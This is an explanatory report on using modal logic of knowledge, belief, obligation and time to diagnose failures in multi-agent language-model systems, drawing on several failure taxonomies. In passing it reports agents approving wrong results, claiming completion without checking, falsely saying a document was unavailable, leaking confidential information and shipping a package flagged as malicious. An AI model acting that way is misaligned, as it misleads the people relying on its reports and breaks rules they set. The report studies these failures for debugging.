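# Using modal logic to debug systems of AI agents that reason about knowledge, belief and obligation

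## Semantic failures and the logic of possible worlds

Modal logic is the study of reasoning with expressions such as "necessarily" and "possibly". More broadly, the term covers a family of systems with similar rules, including logics of knowledge, belief, obligation and time (*Modal Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers developed most of these systems between the 1910s and the 1960s. In the 1980s, computer scientists began using them to describe what the processes in a network know about one another. Some researchers now apply them to groups of AI agents, which are programs that exchange messages and act on one another's reports.

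Such a group can fail even when every program runs and every message arrives. For example, suppose three agents release software. A tester runs the tests on version 1 and reports "tests passed". A builder may then push version 2, which becomes the current version. A deployer that has read only the tester's report ships whatever version is current. Let p be "the current version passes its tests" and q be "the builder has pushed version 2". When the deployer acts, the system is in one of three conditions.

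| World | Has the builder pushed version 2? (q) | Does the current version pass? (p) |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | yes | yes |

In w2 the users receive a broken program. In w3 they receive a working one, because version 2 happens to be sound, although nobody has tested it.

Suppose the log shows the tester's message, the deployer reading it and the deployer shipping, with no push in between. The system was in w1, and p was true. Whether the deployer knew p depends on what else could have happened. If the system blocks all pushes after a test run, the report was enough for the deployer to know p. If the builder was free to push, nothing the deployer had read ruled out a push, so it didn't know p and shipped a good version by luck. The log is identical in both cases because it records only what happened.

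The log also does not show what the deployer believed. The deployer may have assumed that nobody had pushed, or thought a push quite likely and shipped anyway. Whether it had permission to ship depends on the release rules, which the log does not contain. Under the rule "ship once the tester has reported a pass", the deployer had permission in all three worlds. Under "ship only a version that passes", it had permission in w1 and w3. Under "ship only what you know to pass", it had permission in none of them, provided the builder could push.

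Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, points to other gaps of this sort: a message can arrive without the recipient understanding it, and a reviewer can record an approval that it had no authority to give. Sulc calls these "semantic failures", and diagnosing them requires reasoning about knowledge, belief, causality and obligation. More precisely, a semantic failure is a failure in what agents know, believe, mean or are permitted to do, in a system whose programs and messages work as built. This includes a deployer taking "tests passed" to be about the current version when the tester meant version 1, but not a lost message or a crashed test runner.

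### Worlds, accessibility and the two operators

The standard tool for making these notions exact is the Kripke model, which has three parts. The first is a set of possible worlds, each a complete way the system could be. The second is an accessibility relation, which determines which worlds count when evaluating a modal formula at a given world. The third is a valuation, which assigns true or false to every proposition in each world. The table above is the valuation for the deployment example.

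*Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (Goubault, Kniazev and Rajsbaum, 2023) describes a possible world of a distributed system as the combination of all the agents' local states (the information available to each), sometimes with the state of the environment, such as messages in transit. No agent observes a world directly, because it is an abstraction for someone reasoning about the system from outside.

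In this structure, the box, □φ, is true at a world w when φ is true in every world accessible from w. The diamond, ◇φ, is true at w when φ is true in at least one of them. Either operator can define the other, since ◇φ is equivalent to ¬□¬φ, meaning that φ is possible when its negation is not necessary.

For the deployer's knowledge, one world is accessible from another when the deployer cannot tell the two apart. It has read the same message in w1, w2 and w3, so from each world all three are accessible. Reading the box as "the deployer knows" and writing it K, the value of K p at w1 takes two steps to find:

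1. The worlds accessible from w1 are w1, w2 and w3.
2. The valuation makes p true in w1 and w3 and false in w2, so p is not true in every accessible world, and K p is false at w1.

The same worlds are accessible from w2 and w3, so K p is false there too. The deployer does not know that the current version passes, even in the two worlds where it passes.

The deployer does know something weaker. The current version passes in every world where the builder has not pushed, so ¬q → p holds in all three worlds and K(¬q → p) is true. That conditional is all the deployer learned from "tests passed". For K p, it would also have needed K ¬q, and nobody had told it that. A message from the builder saying "no push since the test" would have removed w2 and w3 from the accessible worlds, leaving only w1 and making K p true. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) make the general point in *Reasoning About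 Knowledge* that the fewer worlds an agent considers possible, the more it knows.

With several agents, each agent has its own accessibility relation, and each operator is labelled with an agent's name. The builder can tell w1 from the other two worlds, because it knows whether it has pushed, but it cannot tell w2 from w3 until someone tests version 2. So in w1 the builder knows p and the deployer does not. In every world the builder knows whether q, so the nested formula K_deployer(K_builder q ∨ K_builder ¬q) is true everywhere. The deployer does not know whether there was a push, but it knows that the builder knows. Fagin and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which one agent does not know whether it is sunny in San Francisco but knows that another agent does.

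The choice of worlds involves assumptions. Version 1 passed in all three worlds of the table, so in this model the tester's report is true and no agent doubts it. An analyst who distrusts the tester needs a fourth world, with no push and p false. The working rule in Fagin and colleagues is that the description of the worlds can omit facts everyone takes for granted, but must include anything relevant that some agent might be uncertain about. If a relevant possibility is missing, agents in the model will know things that the real agents don't. Someone who forgot that the builder could push would have drawn only w1 and concluded that the deployer knew p.

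### Four readings of the same operators

The definitions of box and diamond never change. Different notions come from different accessibility relations, and one set of worlds can have several relations at once. The table below follows Sulc's list of readings and adds the relation each one gives in the deployment example.

| Reading | □φ | ◇φ | w′ is accessible from w when | Deployment example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
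| Knowledge (K) | the agent knows φ | φ is compatible with what the agent knows | the agent cannot tell w′ from w | deployer: from each world, all three |
| Belief (B) | the agent believes φ | φ is compatible with what the agent believes | w′ fits the agent's beliefs at w | deployer that assumes no push: from each world, only w1 |
| Obligation (O) and permission (P) | φ is obligatory | φ is permissible | w′ is acceptable under the norms in force at w | rule "the current version must pass": from each world, w1 and w3 |
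| Time | φ holds at every next step | φ holds at some next step | w′ can come directly after w | from w1, all three; from w2, only w2; from w3, only w3 |

In w2, version 2 is broken. The deployer assumes that nobody has pushed, so w1 is the only world compatible with its beliefs. Since p is true in w1, B p is true at w2, but p is false there, so the deployer has a false belief. O p is also true at w2, because p holds in both acceptable worlds. The system is violating this obligation, as expressed by O p ∧ ¬p. Pushing is permissible under this rule, since q is true in w3 and w3 is acceptable. If the rule were a code freeze after testing, only w1 would be acceptable, the builder would have a duty not to push, and w3 would count as a violation even though the users got a working program.

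On the temporal reading, the current version passes at w1, but "p at every next step" is false there because a push can lead to w2. A push can make p false because p is about whichever version is current, while the tester's report is about version 1 and stays true. For the temporal box, Sulc takes accessible worlds to be the possible next steps, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the accessibility relation to be "earlier than", so that □φ means that φ will hold at all later times. A specification has to state which definition it uses, since "every later version passes" is a stronger claim than "the next version passes".

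Defining knowledge as true belief, B p ∧ p, avoids a separate relation for knowledge but gives the wrong answer in the deployment example. The deployer would count as knowing p in w1 and w3, although in w3 its belief is true only by accident, because it thinks version 1 is current. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* illustrates the same problem with a three-world model in which the agent believes p everywhere and p is true in two worlds. If knowledge is instead defined by a relation of indistinguishability derived from the belief relation, the agent knows p in only one of those two worlds. Applied to the deployer, that derivation correctly links all three worlds, so the deployer knows p in none of them.

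### Frame conditions

The properties of an accessibility relation determine which general principles hold for its operator. A frame is a set of worlds with a relation on it. A valuation specifies which propositions are true at which worlds, and a formula is valid on a frame when it is true at every world under every valuation. Five conditions on the relation matter most here, and each makes one formula valid. The last column lists the relations from the deployment example that meet each condition.

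| Name | Condition on the relation | Valid formula | Meaning for knowledge | Met in the example by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | reflexive: every world has access to itself | □φ → φ | what an agent knows is true | knowledge, time |
| 4 | transitive: if u has access to v and v to w, then u has access to w | □φ → □□φ | an agent that knows φ knows that it knows | all four |
| 5 | Euclidean: if u has access to v and to w, then v has access to w | ◇φ → □◇φ | an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not | knowledge, belief, obligation |
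| B | symmetric: if u has access to v, then v has access to u | φ → □◇φ | if φ is true, the agent knows that φ is compatible with what it knows | knowledge |
| D | serial: every world has access to at least one world | □φ → ◇φ | the agent's knowledge is consistent | all four |

Each condition holds exactly when its formula is valid. To prove this for T, first suppose every world has access to itself. If □φ is true at w, then φ is true in every world accessible from w, including w itself. Now suppose some world w lacks access to itself. Let φ be false at w and true everywhere else. Then □φ is true at w while φ is false there, so T fails. This happens at world w2 under the deployer's belief relation, where B p is true but p is false, and w2 is not among the worlds that fit the deployer's beliefs.

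Axiom 5, ◇φ → □◇φ, is valid when the accessibility relation is Euclidean. Suppose ◇φ is true at u because φ is true at some accessible world v, and let w be any world accessible from u. Because the relation is Euclidean, v is also accessible from w, so ◇φ is true at w. This holds for every world w accessible from u, so □◇φ is true at u.

An analyst can use this correspondence to start from a principle, such as "this agent's reports about what it knows are always true", and derive the properties the relation must have, or to start from a relation and derive the principles that follow from it.

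The formula □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), which logicians call K after Kripke, is valid on every frame. For knowledge, it means that an agent that knows "if φ then ψ" and knows φ also knows ψ. Every logical truth is true in all worlds, so every agent also knows all logical truths. The literature calls such agents logically omniscient. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that a child in one of their puzzles may have enough information to work out that its own forehead is muddy and still not be bright enough to do so. Kripke models describe what follows from an agent's information, not whether the agent draws the conclusion.

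### S5 for knowledge, KD45 for belief, KD for obligation

Logicians name a system by the principles it contains. S5 has K, T and 5, from which 4, B and D follow. KD45 has K, D, 4 and 5, and KD has only K and D.

Fagin and colleagues base their use of S5 for knowledge on the agent's information. If that information determines which worlds the agent cannot tell apart, then one world is accessible from another exactly when the agent has the same information in both. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and S5 describes relations with those three properties. The argument is hard to dispute for a deployer whose information is the list of messages it has read.

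The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) sets out objections to S5 as an account of knowledge in general. Jaakko Hintikka, who wrote the first book on epistemic logic, rejected principle 5. For Hintikka, a world is accessible when the agent knows at least as much there as it does now. A world in which the agent has learned something more is then accessible from the present one, but not the reverse, so the relation lacks the symmetry that S5 requires. Timothy Williamson rejects principle 4 for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. These objections don't affect the use of K to describe which worlds an agent's inputs leave open, but they matter when someone reads K as a claim about what the agent could report about itself. S5 implies that the deployer, which does not know p, knows that it does not know p.

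Belief cannot satisfy T, since beliefs can be false. The standard system replaces T with D, which rules out believing a contradiction, and keeps 4 and 5, so that agents are right about what they do and do not believe. The deployer's belief relation, with every world pointing to w1, meets all three conditions. Without D, a world could have no accessible worlds. Every formula of the form B φ would then be true at that world, because there would be no accessible world where φ is false, and the agent would believe everything.

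If S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief are combined with the principle that agents believe whatever they know, an agent that believes it knows φ really does know φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Frans Voorbraak. To see why it holds, suppose an agent believes that it knows φ when it does not. By 5 it knows that it does not know φ, so by the added principle it also believes that it does not know φ. Its beliefs are then contradictory, which D forbids. This matters for debugging overconfident agents because the most natural description of the deployer in w2, "it thought it knew that the current version passed", cannot be true in the combined system. The deployer can falsely believe p, but it cannot falsely believe that it knows p. Recording that mistake requires giving up one of the assumptions, and dropping 5 means giving up the indistinguishability reading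 that was the reason for using S5. Adding another plausible principle, that agents believe they know whatever they believe, would make every belief count as knowledge.

T cannot hold for obligation, because agents break rules. The usual system, KD, instead requires every world to have at least one acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls KD "standard deontic logic" and notes that D rules out conflicting duties, so nothing is obligatory together with its negation. Whether real duties ever conflict has long been disputed, but for software the question is practical. Suppose the deployer must ship before noon and must ship only tested versions, and no version can finish its tests by noon. Then no world is acceptable, so the box makes every statement obligatory and the diamond makes none permissible. An analyst should therefore use D to check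 the rulebook before blaming an agent for breaking a rule.

Logicians deliberately leave axioms 4 and 5 out of KD. The example's rule satisfies both, but only because the same rule applies in every world. A team may have a duty to adopt a rule that it has not yet adopted, such as retesting after every push. Retesting then ought to be obligatory but is not obligatory yet. A logic that treated a doubled "ought" as a single one could not express this difference. Standard deontic logic also has well-known paradoxes, which have led logicians to develop many variants.

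### Origins

Modern modal logic began as a logic of necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic* dates its development from C. I. Lewis's work of 1918 to that of Saul Kripke in the early 1960s. Ernst Mally published an early logic of obligation in 1926, but it had a serious defect, since it implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case. Georg Henrik von Wright made a fresh start in 1951 with work on both knowledge and obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, his first system of obligation could not express a violation, O p ∧ ¬p, which is the formula that describes w2. Other logicians soon solved this problem by letting the operators apply to whole statements, and von Wright followed them.

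Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) explained both notions in terms of possible worlds. This semantics is named after Kripke, though Goubault and colleagues also credit Rudolf Carnap, Stig Kanger and Hintikka.

The logic of possible worlds moved into computing in the 1980s. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 2000), whose first version appeared in 1984, proposed that communication in a distributed system is a change in the system's state of knowledge. The book by Fagin, Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi turned that idea into a general method. Its agents can be people, robots or even the wires in a computer, because ascribing knowledge to something only means describing which possibilities its state rules out. Developers can therefore apply the method to an AI agent without first deciding whether the agent has a mind.

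Sulc applies the method to debugging systems of AI agents and notes that the accessibility relation is usually the hard part to write down. One sentence was enough in the deployment example, but for a robot the relation depends on which situations the camera can distinguish, and in code review it depends on whose judgement should count. Sulc proposes learning the relation from the agents' behaviour.

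## Deciding whether a failure concerns knowledge, belief or obligation

Someone debugging a system of agents has to decide which accessibility relation a failure involves before writing that relation down. Knowledge depends on what an agent had read, belief on what it took for granted, and obligation on the rules in force, so each requires different evidence. Some failures involve none of the three, and a modal formula would not help with them.

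The classification also affects the repair. If the deployer shipped a broken version because it had not heard about the push, a message from the builder would have prevented the failure. If it had heard about the push and shipped anyway, the system needs a check that blocks the release, because another message would make no difference.

### How teams of language-model agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the first structured taxonomy of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They used grounded theory, which builds categories from what recurs in the material, and arrived at 14 failure modes in three categories. To check consistency, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But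 15 traces are few for 14 modes, and the rarer ones can hardly have come up. A language model then extended the labelling to more than 1,600 traces.

The share of failures in each category differs between versions of the taxonomy. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an early version, based on more than 200 traces from seven software frameworks. In that version, 41.77% of failures came from how the system was specified, 36.94% from misalignment between agents and 21.30% from poor verification of the work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists later figures, in which misalignment accounts for 32.3% of failures. Withheld information accounts for only 0.8%, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%.

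Cemri and colleagues count a failure only when the system misses its objective. By that definition, nothing went wrong in w3, where the deployer shipped an untested version that happened to work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compares failed runs with successful ones, which shows how common such luck is. The MAST mode that best distinguished them was incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

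*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for debates. In most of the debates, three to seven agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise for up to five rounds. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other subjects. Of the 3,543 that ended in a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round, and the researchers based their taxonomy of failures on those. Language models summarised each debate and proposed labels, which the researchers helped to prune into six broad categories with finer subcategories. Three people also annotated each of 200 debates. The automatic labels scored 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for fine ones against the agreed human labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

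Failures of recovery, in which the group does not repair an error or keep the better answer, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Failures of consensus, in which the group settles on an answer in a flawed way, appeared in 83.4%. The researchers also labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table compares the successful debates with failed debates on the same six question sets, which exclude coding.

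| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Any recovery failure | 37% | 94% |
| Any consensus failure | 51% | 93% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Any error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that runs for several rounds and ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The gap in persistent wrong framing, where agents keep a mistaken reading of the problem after someone has offered a correction, is more informative. Part of this gap may come from the labelling, since the model that labelled successful debates did not know the outcome, while the procedure for failed debates assumed they had failed. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large gaps. The equal rates for reasoning errors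 suggest that the procedure did not inflate every label.

They also varied the design of the teams. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, a retrieval tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, as one would expect if the agents had lacked information. Going from three agents to seven did not reduce it significantly. All the debaters were open-weight models, some of them small, so the rates may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

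In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including Opus-5 and GPT-5.6, and gave each agent private documents and a different person or organisation to work for. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs but did not estimate how often each occurs. No agent in any run went back to a source on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. Stronger models evidently still make the deployer's mistake of treating a report as settled fact.

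### Writing the failures as formulas

The table below translates nine failure modes into the notation of the previous section. The cited taxonomies define these modes in ordinary language, and the translations are this report's own. Two rows use invented examples from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that deploy such systems. The letters a and b stand for agents, and φ stands for the fact at issue.

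| Failure mode | Documented by | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | MAST; Pitre and colleagues | K_a φ ∧ ¬K_b φ ∧ O(φ → K_b φ) | a knows φ and b does not, although b should know it if it is true |
| Ignored correction | Pitre and colleagues | c ∧ ¬φ ∧ B_a φ | a has received a correction (c) and still believes something false |
| Premature consensus | Pitre and colleagues | B_a φ ∧ B_b φ ∧ ¬K_a φ ∧ ¬K_b φ | everyone believes φ and nobody knows it |
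| Unverified completion | MAST; Shekkizhar and colleagues | r ∧ ¬K_a φ | a reports that the work is done (r) without knowing that it is (φ) |
| False "not provided" | Shekkizhar and colleagues | h ∧ B_a ¬h | another agent holds the file (h), and a believes that none does |
| Misjudged colleague | Reid and colleagues | K_b φ ∧ ¬K_a K_b φ | b knows φ, and a does not know that b knows |
| One word, two meanings | Reid and colleagues | K_a s ∧ B_b t ∧ ¬t | a knows one thing (s), and b takes a's message to mean another (t), which is false |
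| Breached role | Shekkizhar and colleagues | s ∧ O ¬s | a package ships (s) although the rules forbid it |
| Wrong calculation | Pitre and colleagues | none | |

The formula for withheld information needs all three parts, because K_a φ ∧ ¬K_b φ also holds when an agent does its job by keeping its client's price limit from the other side in a negotiation. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe the reverse case, in a dispute over a service outage. The two sides agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent had revealed the confidential cause of the outage. This violated O ¬K_b φ, because the other side, b, came to know φ.

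The duty to inform is O(φ → K_b φ) rather than the simpler O K_b φ, because whatever an agent knows is true, and so O K_b φ implies O φ. If φ is "the package is malicious", a duty to tell the release engineer about it would then imply a duty to make the package malicious.

The formula for premature consensus can be true when φ is true, as in the deployer's lucky release in w3. This fits the finding that a fifth of the successful debates contained a premature consensus. Persistent wrong framing is a false belief, in which the agent's belief relation leaves out the actual world. Corrections that only rule out more worlds can't restore that world, so the agent has to reconsider a possibility it had excluded.

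An agent that ignores a correction and still believes φ can be hard to represent in the logic. Suppose the correction is conclusive, so that φ is false in every world compatible with what the agent has read. Then K_a ¬φ is true. If agents believe whatever they know, B_a ¬φ is also true. Together with B_a φ, this gives the agent contradictory beliefs, which principle D forbids. To record the failure, an analyst must either treat the correction as inconclusive or drop the assumption that agents believe what their information implies. For language models, dropping the assumption is often more realistic.

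In the "one word, two meanings" row, the analyst has to notice the ambiguity before writing the formula. Reid and colleagues imagine a power-grid agent that tells a public-relations agent that a substation is "stable". The sender means that the substation is within technical limits but still fragile. The recipient takes it to mean that the substation is repaired, and tells residents to resume normal use, which overloads it. An analyst who represents "stable" by a single proposition will find that the sender knew it and told the recipient, and will see no failure. The recipient's false belief appears only when each meaning has its own proposition, and the logic does not help the analyst notice that two are needed.

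### Failures that need other tools

A Kripke model cannot represent a wrong calculation as a belief because its agents are logically omniscient. An agent can believe that 17 times 24 is 418 only if this is true in every world it considers possible, but the product is 408 in all of them. The same problem arises when an agent has all the evidence but does not draw the conclusion. Shekkizhar and colleagues found negotiating agents that recorded the other side's unsupported offers but never inferred that the other side was deceiving them. If the records were enough to prove the deception, the agents in a Kripke model would know about it.

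How much this limitation matters depends on the agents' task. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful cases. But calculation and representation errors appeared in 25.9% of failed debates on financial questions, compared with 2.7% elsewhere. Someone debugging a team of agents that prepares accounts would therefore check the arithmetic before asking what each agent knew.

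Modal logic can express some other failures, but only with temporal operators. Shekkizhar and colleagues report agents acting on approvals that had lapsed, and lead agents filing their work before colleagues had replied. A formula about a single moment can't express that an approval was valid on Monday but not on Tuesday. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write temporal rules for individual agents with two operators, G for "at every point from now on" and F for "at some point from now on". Their example G(search → F cite) requires a citation to follow every search. A rule against acting on lapsed approvals would be G(e → v), where e is "the agent executes the action" and v is "the approval is in force". Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow, and of six aspects of compliance, every model was weakest on the order of the steps. Describing oscillating consensus,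 in which a group keeps switching between answers, also requires temporal operators, because each snapshot may look like ordinary disagreement.

Adding time to the logic does not let it represent degrees of confidence. The operator B records only whether an agent believes something, so a barely convinced agent looks the same as a certain one. In the debates of Pitre and colleagues, the agents' stated confidence rose by 10.49 points from the first round to the last when the final answer was wrong, and by 5.54 points when it was right. Debates that reached a wrong answer still ended with an average confidence of 89.34 out of 100. Describing that overconfidence requires a probability for each world as well as a list of the worlds an agent considers possible, and so does expressing a release rule such as "ship only if the chance of a defect is below 1%".

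### Four questions about a failed run

An analyst can start from the act that caused the damage and identify the fact it relied on. For the deployer, the act is shipping and the fact is p, "the current version passes its tests". The analyst can then classify the failure by asking four questions.

1. **Was the fact true?** The answer has to come from the state of the environment, such as the files and databases, because the agents' own messages may be wrong. If p was false, the agent did not know it.
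2. **Could the agent tell?** The analyst lists everything the agent had received and looks for another possible run in which it would have received the same things and p would have been false. If there is such a run, K p is false, even if p was true.
3. **Did the agent act as if it could?** An unqualified report, or a step that makes sense only if p is true, suggests that the agent believed p. It does not prove it, since the agent may have been gambling or lying. If the agent could tell and acted otherwise, the fault lies in its reasoning or its aims, and more information will not help.
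4. **Was the act permitted?** This depends on the rules and on the agent's role, and the analyst should ask it whatever the other answers were. An agent can break a rule knowingly, or follow every rule and still act on a false belief.

If the answers depend on when something happened or how sure the agent was, the formula must also represent time or probability. Finding which agent introduced the error is a separate problem with its own methods.

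In an antitrust task described by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. A colleague that the agent had never contacted held the report. The agent wrote as if it had established that the report was unavailable, but this was false, and nothing it had read settled the question. That is a failure of knowledge, probably with a false belief. The agent could also have been lying, and Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an outside observer needs the environment's logs to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Whether the agent broke a rule depends on whether its instructions required it to ask for the report. If it made an honest mistake, making agents ask every listed colleague before declaring a document missing would address the problem.

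In a software-release task, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and a release-engineer agent shipped it anyway. If the release rules made that warning binding, the failure is a breach of obligation, s ∧ O ¬s (the package was shipped and ought not to have been), whatever the engineer believed. The remedy is a gate in the release software that enforces the "BLOCK", because in these systems the message alone cannot stop a release, and the engineer could ignore a second warning too.

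## Specifying what each agent must know

Whether an agent could tell that a fact was true depends on what it had received and on what else could have happened. A specification must define both before anyone can evaluate the knowledge operator K. The standard tool for this is the interpreted system, which Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) describe compactly in *Common knowledge revisited*.

### Runs and local states

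In an interpreted system, a global state lists every agent's local state and the state of the environment at one moment. A run assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it describes one complete execution. A system is the set of all possible runs, and a point is a run at a particular time. An interpretation assigns a truth value to each basic proposition.

The points are the possible worlds. An agent cannot tell two points apart when it has the same local state at both, so K φ is true at a point when φ is true at every point where the agent has the same local state. The accessibility relation follows from the runs and the local states, so nobody has to specify it by hand.

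The deployment example needs three runs. In all of them the deployer reads "tests passed" at time 1 and ships at time 3. At time 2 the builder does nothing in run r1, pushes a broken version in r2 and pushes a sound one in r3. The points at time 3 are the worlds w1, w2 and w3. If the deployer's local state is the list of messages it has read, that state is the same at all three points. K p is then false at all three, because p ("the current version passes its tests") is false at w2.

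An agent's knowledge depends on which runs the system allows, as well as on the run that occurs. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses 2016) gives the example of a message from Alice that reaches Bob one time step after she sends it. If every message in the system takes exactly one step, Alice knows by then that hers has arrived. If the system can lose or delay messages, she does not know this, although the run is the same. Similarly, blocking pushes after a test removes r2 and r3, so the deployer knows p.

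What the deployer knows also depends on whether its local state includes a clock reading. No push can happen before time 2, so p is true at time 1 in every run. But if the local state contains only the message, that state is the same at time 1 as at time 3 of r2, where p is false, so the deployer does not know p even at time 1. With a clock reading, it would know p at time 1 and could safely ship then.

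### The local state of a language-model agent

As a rule of thumb, Moses says that the local state should contain the local information the agent may use when deciding what to do. For a language model, several choices of local state could fit this rule. Suppose the builder pushed version 2 and sent the deployer a notice. The deployer's software later summarised the conversation, which removed the notice from the context window (the text the model receives when it produces its next output). The software saved the notice in a memory file that the deployer never opened. Whether the deployer knows q ("the builder has pushed version 2") depends on the choice of local state.

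| Local state | Does the deployer know q? | What "knows" then means |
|---|---|---|
| everything it has ever received | yes | someone had told it |
| the context window | no | the fact follows from the text in front of the model |
| the context window and the memory file | yes | it had the fact on file |
| the context window and everything its tools can fetch | yes, if a tool can read the repository | it could have found out |
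| the model's weights alone | no | the fact follows from its training |

The context window fits the rule best, since the model's next output depends only on the text in it, the weights and some random sampling. An analyst can then treat opening a file or calling a tool as an action whose result enters the context. Before the deployer opens the memory file, it does not know about the push, but it could find out by opening the file. The fault is that it did not look, which better context management or a compulsory look-up would fix. Another notice from the builder might be lost in the same way.

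Halpern and Moses point out that the complete history gives an agent at least as much knowledge of the basic facts as any other choice. So if the deployer could not have known q even from everything it had ever received, no change to its memory would have helped.

The weights are the same in every run of a given system, so adding them to the local state does not help to tell points apart. But they affect what an agent does in each local state, and therefore which runs are possible. Replacing the tester's model with one that sometimes reports a pass without running the tests would add runs to the system, and the deployer would then know less even though the deployer itself had not changed.

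Tool results differ in which possibilities they rule out. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) divides tools into three kinds: observers, such as sensors and database queries; computations, which transform existing observations by fixed rules; and generators, such as a second language model used as an expert. Common agent frameworks record the results of all three as observations. Suppose the deployer asks an "expert" model whether the current version is safe, and it answers yes. If that model has no test results for version 2, it could have given the same answer in r2, so the deployer still does not know p.

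Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that a generator's output should never count as an observation. Their argument is conceptual, without measurements, and the definition of K supports a less sweeping rule. After a database query returns an old copy, the deployer may also still not know whether p is true. The deployer would know p from a model's "yes" if, in that system, the model said yes only when p was true. That is hard to guarantee for a language model, so their rule is still a sensible default.

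Asking the agent itself does not solve the problem. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that receives the same question, in the same text, in two worlds. The question has an answer in world A but not in world B. An honest model would answer correctly in A and decline to answer in B, each with probability at least 1 − ε. But the text alone fixes the probabilities of the model's responses, so they are the same in both worlds. The probabilities of answering correctly and of declining would then add up to at least 2 − 2ε, which is impossible when ε is below 0.5 because the sum would exceed 1. The paper's solution is to let the response depend on something besides the question, which for the deployer could be a fresh reading of the repository.

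### A missing message or a missing test

When an agent doesn't know a fact, another agent may be able to supply it. We can test for this by checking whether the fact is distributed knowledge in the group. Halpern and Moses define a group's distributed knowledge as what someone would know if they had all its members' local states. A fact is distributed knowledge when it is true at every point that no member can distinguish from the actual one. The table below leaves out the tester because the tester knows only that version 1 passed.

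| Actual world | Worlds the builder cannot rule out | Worlds the deployer cannot rule out | Worlds neither can rule out | Is p distributed knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | w1 | w1, w2, w3 | w1 | yes |
| w2 | w2, w3 | w1, w2, w3 | w2, w3 | no |
| w3 | w2, w3 | w1, w2, w3 | w2, w3 | no |

In w1 the builder knows p, and the deployer would have known it too if the builder had sent the message "no push since the test". In w2 the builder could have reported the push, which would have been a good reason to hold the release, but only a new test could have shown that version 2 is broken. So before adding a communication step because the deployer did not know p, a debugger should check whether any other agent knew it.

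*Global Coherence* (2026) studies teams of language-model agents in which every member is right about its own part but the team is still wrong. In its experiments, changing how the models did inference did not remove the failures, but giving an agent the missing part of the state did. These results support treating such failures as a lack of information, since better reasoning cannot recover a fact that the agent's inputs leave open.

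### Knowledge of preconditions

Most specifications list what must be true when an agent acts and do not mention knowledge. Moses shows that they still impose requirements on what the agent knows. In his example, a cash machine may pay only customers with good credit. One day it cannot reach the bank, so it refuses Alice, who has plenty of money. If it paid her without being able to check her credit, it would also pay customers without good credit in the same situation.

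The general claim is the knowledge of preconditions principle: if φ is a necessary condition for an agent's action, then knowing φ is also a necessary condition for that action. Here "necessary condition" means that φ is true at every point of the system where the agent acts. The proof assumes that the agent's local state settles whether it acts. For the deployer, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose p is true at every point where the deployer ships, but the deployer ships at some point x without knowing p.
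2. Since K p is false at x, there is a point y where the deployer has the same local state and p is false.
3. The local state settles whether the deployer ships, so it also ships at y.
4. But p is false at y, which contradicts the supposition that p is true wherever the deployer ships.

The version released in w1 works, so the run passes an outcome check of the form "if the deployer ships, then p". It fails the condition "if the deployer ships, then K p", because the deployer has the same local state in w2 and would ship a broken version there.

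The two conditions are equivalent across the whole system. The first implies the second by the principle, and the second implies the first because whatever an agent knows is true. In a single run, though, the knowledge condition can expose the fault even if the run harmed nobody, whereas the outcome check would find it only after a broken release. To check the knowledge condition, the analyst needs a model of the other possible runs, or a monitor that computes what the deployer could have seen.

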